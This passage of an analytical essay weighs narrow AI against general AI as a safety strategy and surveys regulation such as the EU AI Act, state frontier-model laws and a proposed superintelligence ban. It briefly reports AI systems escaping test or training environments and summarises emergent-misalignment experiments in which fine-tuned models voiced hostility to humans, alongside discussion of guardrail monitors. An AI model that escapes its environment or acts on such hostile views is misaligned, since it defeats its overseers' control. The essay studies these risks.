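The argument about speed has held up well, and AI companies now sell LLMs as agents. The argument about intelligence is less convincing because Gwern counts very different things as actions. One example is attention, a technique neural networks use to give some parts of their input more weight than others. AlphaFold uses attention and is still a tool. Developers can let a system direct its own calculations without letting it spend money or send emails. A tool is still at a disadvantage when learning requires real-world experiments, because it has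 to wait for a person to run them.

Even a careful user might end up with an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the most powerful resource they have may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to have the AI do the work. Another worry is that training can produce agent-like behaviour that nobody asked for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a case in which OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

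These are all objections to relying on a ban on independent action. They give much less reason to expect narrow systems to become broad, since a trading program can act without human approval and still only trade.

Karnofsky had anticipated the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the Institute's theories of safe AI, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This is a fair answer to the Institute, but it means tool AI protects us only if someone can prevent others from building agents.

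### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed building advanced AI as a large collection of services. The Alignment Forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. Each job starts with one text and ends with another, and the system doesn't need to plan beyond that job.

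Drexler's approach restricts the task a system is built for, but not what it knows. He thought a superhuman translator might draw on psychology, history and chemistry and still be safe, because its developers had optimised it only to translate. This differs from the argument that narrow systems are safe because they know too little to cause trouble. If Drexler is right, developers can give a system broad knowledge without making it dangerous, but they have to be confident that a system trained for one task will use its knowledge only for that task.

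Drexler accepted the objection that enough narrow services would add up to general intelligence, which was the purpose of his proposal. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task. He argued that this would be safer than a single general agent, because developers could build and test each part separately and the collection need not pursue any goal as a whole. He also listed risks, including that the services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous AGI agent, and he called for more research on preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging.

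How people connect the services matters a great deal. Suppose a program takes a goal, asks a planning service for a list of steps, passes each step to another service, and repeats this without anyone's approval. The combination is an agent, even though every part of it is bounded. Coding agents already work roughly this way. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to test the combinations too, and users can invent new ones faster than testers can check them.

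### Aguirre's gates and the problem of misuse

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which correspond closely to the three restrictions above. He wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that have all three, and he calls what remains Tool AI. His use of the term is wider than Karnofsky's because it includes systems that act on their own, provided they are narrow or not very capable.

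*Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website, gives examples of systems with only one of three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability): a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Aguirre considers these systems the least worrying. Those with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take serious effort to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't inherently out of their control, and AGI to a pet tiger.

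To enforce this, Aguirre proposes legal and hardware limits on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which makes such limits more practical. But computing power is an indirect measure of what he wants to prevent. Most of today's narrow systems are small enough to fall under the limits, but regulators would have to keep lowering the limits if developers learned to train AGI with less computing power.

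Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone would still get the benefits later, while a catastrophe would be permanent. People who are seriously ill now may not live that long, so the strength of his argument depends on how long the wait is and how likely a catastrophe would be.

Not building AGI would do little to stop people from misusing AI tools. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists and persuade them to help, and Aguirre worries that a capable AI system could take their place. Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model developed to discover medicines could be redirected to propose toxic molecules. Limiting AI to narrow systems wouldn't prevent this, because designing a poison is itself a narrow task. A specialist model may even be worse than an LLM in one respect,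 because it can't detect a suspicious request. Aguirre proposes controlling who can use the most powerful tools and restricting their public release, since users can usually strip the safeguards from a model they can download. That seems right, but these controls would be needed for both narrow and general systems.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also divide the danger into intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the ability to act in the world. They claim that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most such disasters. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no goals and very few affordances. They restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails.

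Scientist AI would have two components. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that a new drug is harmful. The system should report a substantial probability of harm, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and be confidently wrong. Scientist AI could answer questions about any subject, so it would not be narrow AI.

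Bengio and colleagues propose narrowness as a separate option for systems that do act, such as self-driving cars. Developers could train these systems on limited data for one task, or restrict their actions to their own domain. The risk might then be low enough to accept, although they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

They also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then doing it. They would use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to estimate the probability that an answer leads to harm and block the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The same guardrail could check the actions of ordinary agents, but it would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Its developers would therefore have to keep pace with the companies building agents, using a method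 that nobody had tried at the scale of the largest models when it was proposed.

### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence and the problem of competition

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, adopted a version of the strategy as company policy. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes very capable systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real limits on their autonomy. He expects these to be easier to control than an unlimited superintelligence. He accepts limits on generality and autonomy but rejects a limit on capability, because he wants performance far above human level.

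Suleyman's leading example is medicine. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO scored 85% on diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. But MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose LLMs, so, like the coding agent, it has a narrow job but general abilities. Another of his examples is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which covers many domains. His proposal probably depends more on limiting AI's autonomy than on keeping it narrow.

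Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman concedes that this could be a disadvantage, because less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. Every proposal in this section has the same problem. Specialist systems still beat general ones in some fields, but a business with hundreds of small tasks will find it easier to buy one general model than to commission hundreds of specialists. A company that builds only narrow AI reduces the risk from its own products but not from a competitor's AGI. Suleyman proposes that companies and governments coordinate, but gives little detail about how.

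### OpenAI's limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The proposal would not prohibit AI systems from having broad abilities or acting independently.

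OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a text. This is convenient for comparing LLMs, but it would not cover AlphaFold, which doesn't predict text. A specialized model could become superhuman at designing molecules without approaching the proposed limit. The proposal is therefore almost the reverse of Suleyman's, which would allow superhuman skill as long as it stayed within a domain.

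The proposal addresses competition, since shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. When one of its agents got out of a restricted training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, a pause it describes as costly. But Constantin says the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

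### Can further training make a general model narrow?

It would be convenient if developers could turn existing general models into narrow ones. They usually specialise an LLM by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that this can change the model's behaviour far outside that task.

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the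 user asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something more like being an assistant that secretly harms its user.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-up work in which researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and even a very small adjustment to a model could produce it. A misaligned model could still refuse a directly harmful request, so a safety test that consisted only of such requests could miss the problem.

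Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning redirects what is already in the model. They also tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

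This does not mean that ordinary specialisation makes a model malicious. The training examples were harmful, and models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become misaligned in the same way. But the fine-tuned models could still discuss any subject, so the training had changed their behaviour without making them narrow. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build Drexler's safely bounded services by fine-tuning an LLM.

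The experiments provide very little evidence about systems that were narrow from the start. AlphaFold outputs protein structures rather than text, so training it on bad protein data could not make it say that AI should rule humans. Bad data could still make its predictions wrong, but biologists would look for those errors in the predicted structures, which they already know how to test.

Distillation, which Bengio and colleagues mention as a way to make narrow systems, falls in between. Developers use a general model to produce examples of one task, then train a second, usually smaller model on them. The second model might never acquire the first one's breadth if it is trained from scratch, but it already has some if it starts as a small LLM. Researchers could compare the two kinds by testing them on unrelated tasks, then measuring how much extra training each needs to do them well. If a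 model recovers broad abilities after a few hundred examples, it was probably never narrow.

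## Narrow and general-purpose AI in law

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use a company supplies them for. A few uses would be illegal, such as social scoring by governments. Uses that can seriously affect someone's life, such as ranking job applicants or judging who gets a loan, would be "high-risk" and have to meet detailed requirements. Most other uses would face few rules or none. Sorting by purpose suits narrow AI well, because a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows what the program is for and can test whether it treats men and women alike.

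An LLM has thousands of possible uses, and its developer may not have a particular one in mind. If the rules depended only on intended purpose, the developer could avoid them by not stating one. A small company that later built a hiring tool on the LLM would then be responsible for a model it hadn't trained and couldn't inspect. Lawmakers could instead have classified every LLM as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, but that would put the same burden on a model that people mostly use for low-risk tasks, such as writing poems.

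EU governments added "general purpose AI systems" to their version of the law, which they settled in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament's version, from June 2023, set separate duties for "foundation models". France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for such models, partly to protect their own AI companies. A compromise in December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the result as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but question how well it will hold up as the technology changes.

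### The EU's definition

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

This definition sets a much lower bar than AGI. The model has to be competent, but it doesn't have to match human ability, so someone who thinks LLMs are nowhere near AGI can still agree that they are general-purpose models in EU law. The definition doesn't quantify "significant" or "wide", which makes it hard for a developer to know whether the law applies.

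The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation in training to identify general-purpose models, because the Commission decided that listing the tasks a model must perform wasn't feasible. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10²³ on its list of examples were research projects by non-commercial groups.

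The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but they can still produce many kinds of images and videos for many purposes.

Both parts of the test are only indicative. A model that passes is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails may still be general-purpose if it turns out to be broad. The guidelines give examples of narrow models that remain outside the class even with 10²⁴ FLOP of training, ten times the threshold:

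| What the model does | Does it pass the test of compute and output? | General-purpose if it can do nothing else? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Yes | No |
| Writes songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because it can sing words | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Models the weather | No, wrong kind of output | No |

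The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Duties and dates

Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

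The Act adds a second class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in it. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class because the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones, but not because the developer has added safeguards.

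The high-risk rules will be the last to apply, although the Commission proposed them first. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* calls 2 August 2026 the "original" date for most of the Act. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys. For now, the EU has stricter rules in force for general models than for most of the narrow systems the law was originally meant to regulate.

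### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

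Suppose a company trains a text model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the same as a small model that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This amount of compute is about seven times the threshold for general-purpose models, and the model generates text. If it was trained on a broad range of writing, it almost certainly counts as general-purpose. It is well short of the systemic-risk threshold, which is about fourteen times as much compute.

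Suppose another company uses the same 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that transcribes speech. This model also passes the Commission's test, because its output is text, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is the only thing it does competently. The law treats the two models differently only because of their breadth, for which the Commission has no numerical threshold. The test is useful for excluding small models, but someone still has to judge breadth case by case.

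That judgment gets harder if the transcription model began as an LLM. The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as work on the same model, so fine-tuning an LLM for transcription does not create a new one. This seems sensible, since the fine-tuned models in the emergent misalignment experiments could still discuss any subject. If a different company does the fine-tuning, the guidelines generally treat it as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning takes.

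### A general model in a narrow product

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product with an interface and other software around the model. A hiring tool built on an LLM therefore comes under both sets of rules. The LLM's developer has the duties for general-purpose models, and the company that sells the tool will have the high-risk duties, which include managing risks, checking data quality and making sure a person can oversee the results. A company that both develops the LLM and sells the tool has both sets of duties. If the seller had instead trained a small model that could only score job applications, only the high-risk rules would apply.

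The law firm CMS explains that a system containing a general-purpose model itself counts as general-purpose if it can serve a variety of purposes, as a chatbot can. An employer who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, because the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose.

This is a good way to handle the coding agents and medical tools discussed in the previous section, which do narrow jobs using general models. Regulators can ask the developer about the model's broad abilities and the seller about the product's particular job, without having to decide whether the whole product is narrow or general.

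### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers far fewer models. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about 140 times as much compute to qualify. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

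New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill's definition of a frontier model required more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but it did not require breadth, so a large enough weather model would have qualified. The bill also covered models that developers distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended definitions closely follow California's, including the requirement of generality.

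The original New York definition and California's would probably have covered the same models in 2025, because nobody was spending that much on a narrow model. The difference would matter if a company trained a specialist biology model at the scale of today's largest LLMs.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in Congress in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out humanity's disempowerment. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause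 advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The first definition describes what most people call AGI, not ASI, because a system only has to match people to meet it. If OpenAI's Greg Brockman is right that his company has reached AGI, the bill would prohibit a product already on sale. It would not prohibit Stockfish, whose superhuman skill is limited to chess.

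Casar told reporters, including Roll Call's (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But another provision would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These include helping to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, deceiving humans, and automating AI research. None of them requires broad abilities, so the ban could affect narrow systems. It might cover a model that only designs toxic molecules, which is probably what the sponsors want. Read literally, it might also cover a poker program that bluffs, which they surely don't intend.

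The bill's sponsors argue that the AI industry's leaders admit they may lose control of what they are building. Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster, and Casar said that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, although it had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

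*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, because the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are banned characteristics. The article also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

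Banning something for what it could do isn't unusual. Nobody may keep nerve gas at home, for example, even if they never release it. The objection about current models is much stronger. Unlike a pause on developing new models, a ban on possessing existing ones would affect every business that uses them, and Casar's assurances suggest he intended something more limited. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

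The wording is also vague. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed example is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, which good chip-design software arguably has. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues for banning precursors, because a law against extinction is useless if it applies only after extinction has happened. But it also calls for exact thresholds, like those in nuclear treaties, so that developers know in advance what is illegal. Sanders and Casar follow the advice on precursors better than the advice on thresholds.

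### Is a broad model a more dangerous one?

Lawmakers have some reason to pay most attention to broad models, because people can misuse them in more ways and a fault in one model can affect thousands of products. But a specialist model can also help someone make a weapon, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover it. The Commission can add a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to the systemic-risk class, but only if the model is general-purpose. A model that outputs only protein sequences doesn't qualify, even if those proteins could be dangerous. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

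In October 2023, US President Joe Biden addressed this problem with an executive order that set two reporting thresholds. Companies had to report to the government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

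The rules would treat three models very differently:

| Rule | Text model, 7.2 × 10²³ | Transcription model, 7.2 × 10²³ | Protein model, 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, frontier model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

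Biden's lower threshold was also crude. It would have covered a protein model even if its developers had removed all data on viruses and toxins. The model that Urbina and colleagues redirected to propose toxic molecules would have been exempt because it was small and worked with chemicals rather than biological sequences. Setting a threshold for each dangerous subject would help only if regulators knew which subjects to list.

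Compute is also a poor measure of breadth among language models. By the formula above, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, while one with 8 billion needs about 2 trillion. The two may not have the same range of abilities. Better data and distillation can also give a model more abilities for the same compute. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy".

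A compute threshold is defensible because developers can use it. They plan their computing budgets before training starts, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. One number is also cheaper to check than performance on hundreds of tasks, which matters to a small company that only wants to know whether it needs a lawyer. Regulators can then examine the models above the threshold more closely and change the number when it stops working.

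This is a good defence of the EU's first threshold, because a company wrongly included has to write some documents and can argue that its model is narrow. It is a weaker defence when a threshold misses dangerous models, since no one may look at them. It would be a poor defence of a rough test in a criminal ban, because a developer who misjudged whether the ban covered a model could go to prison.
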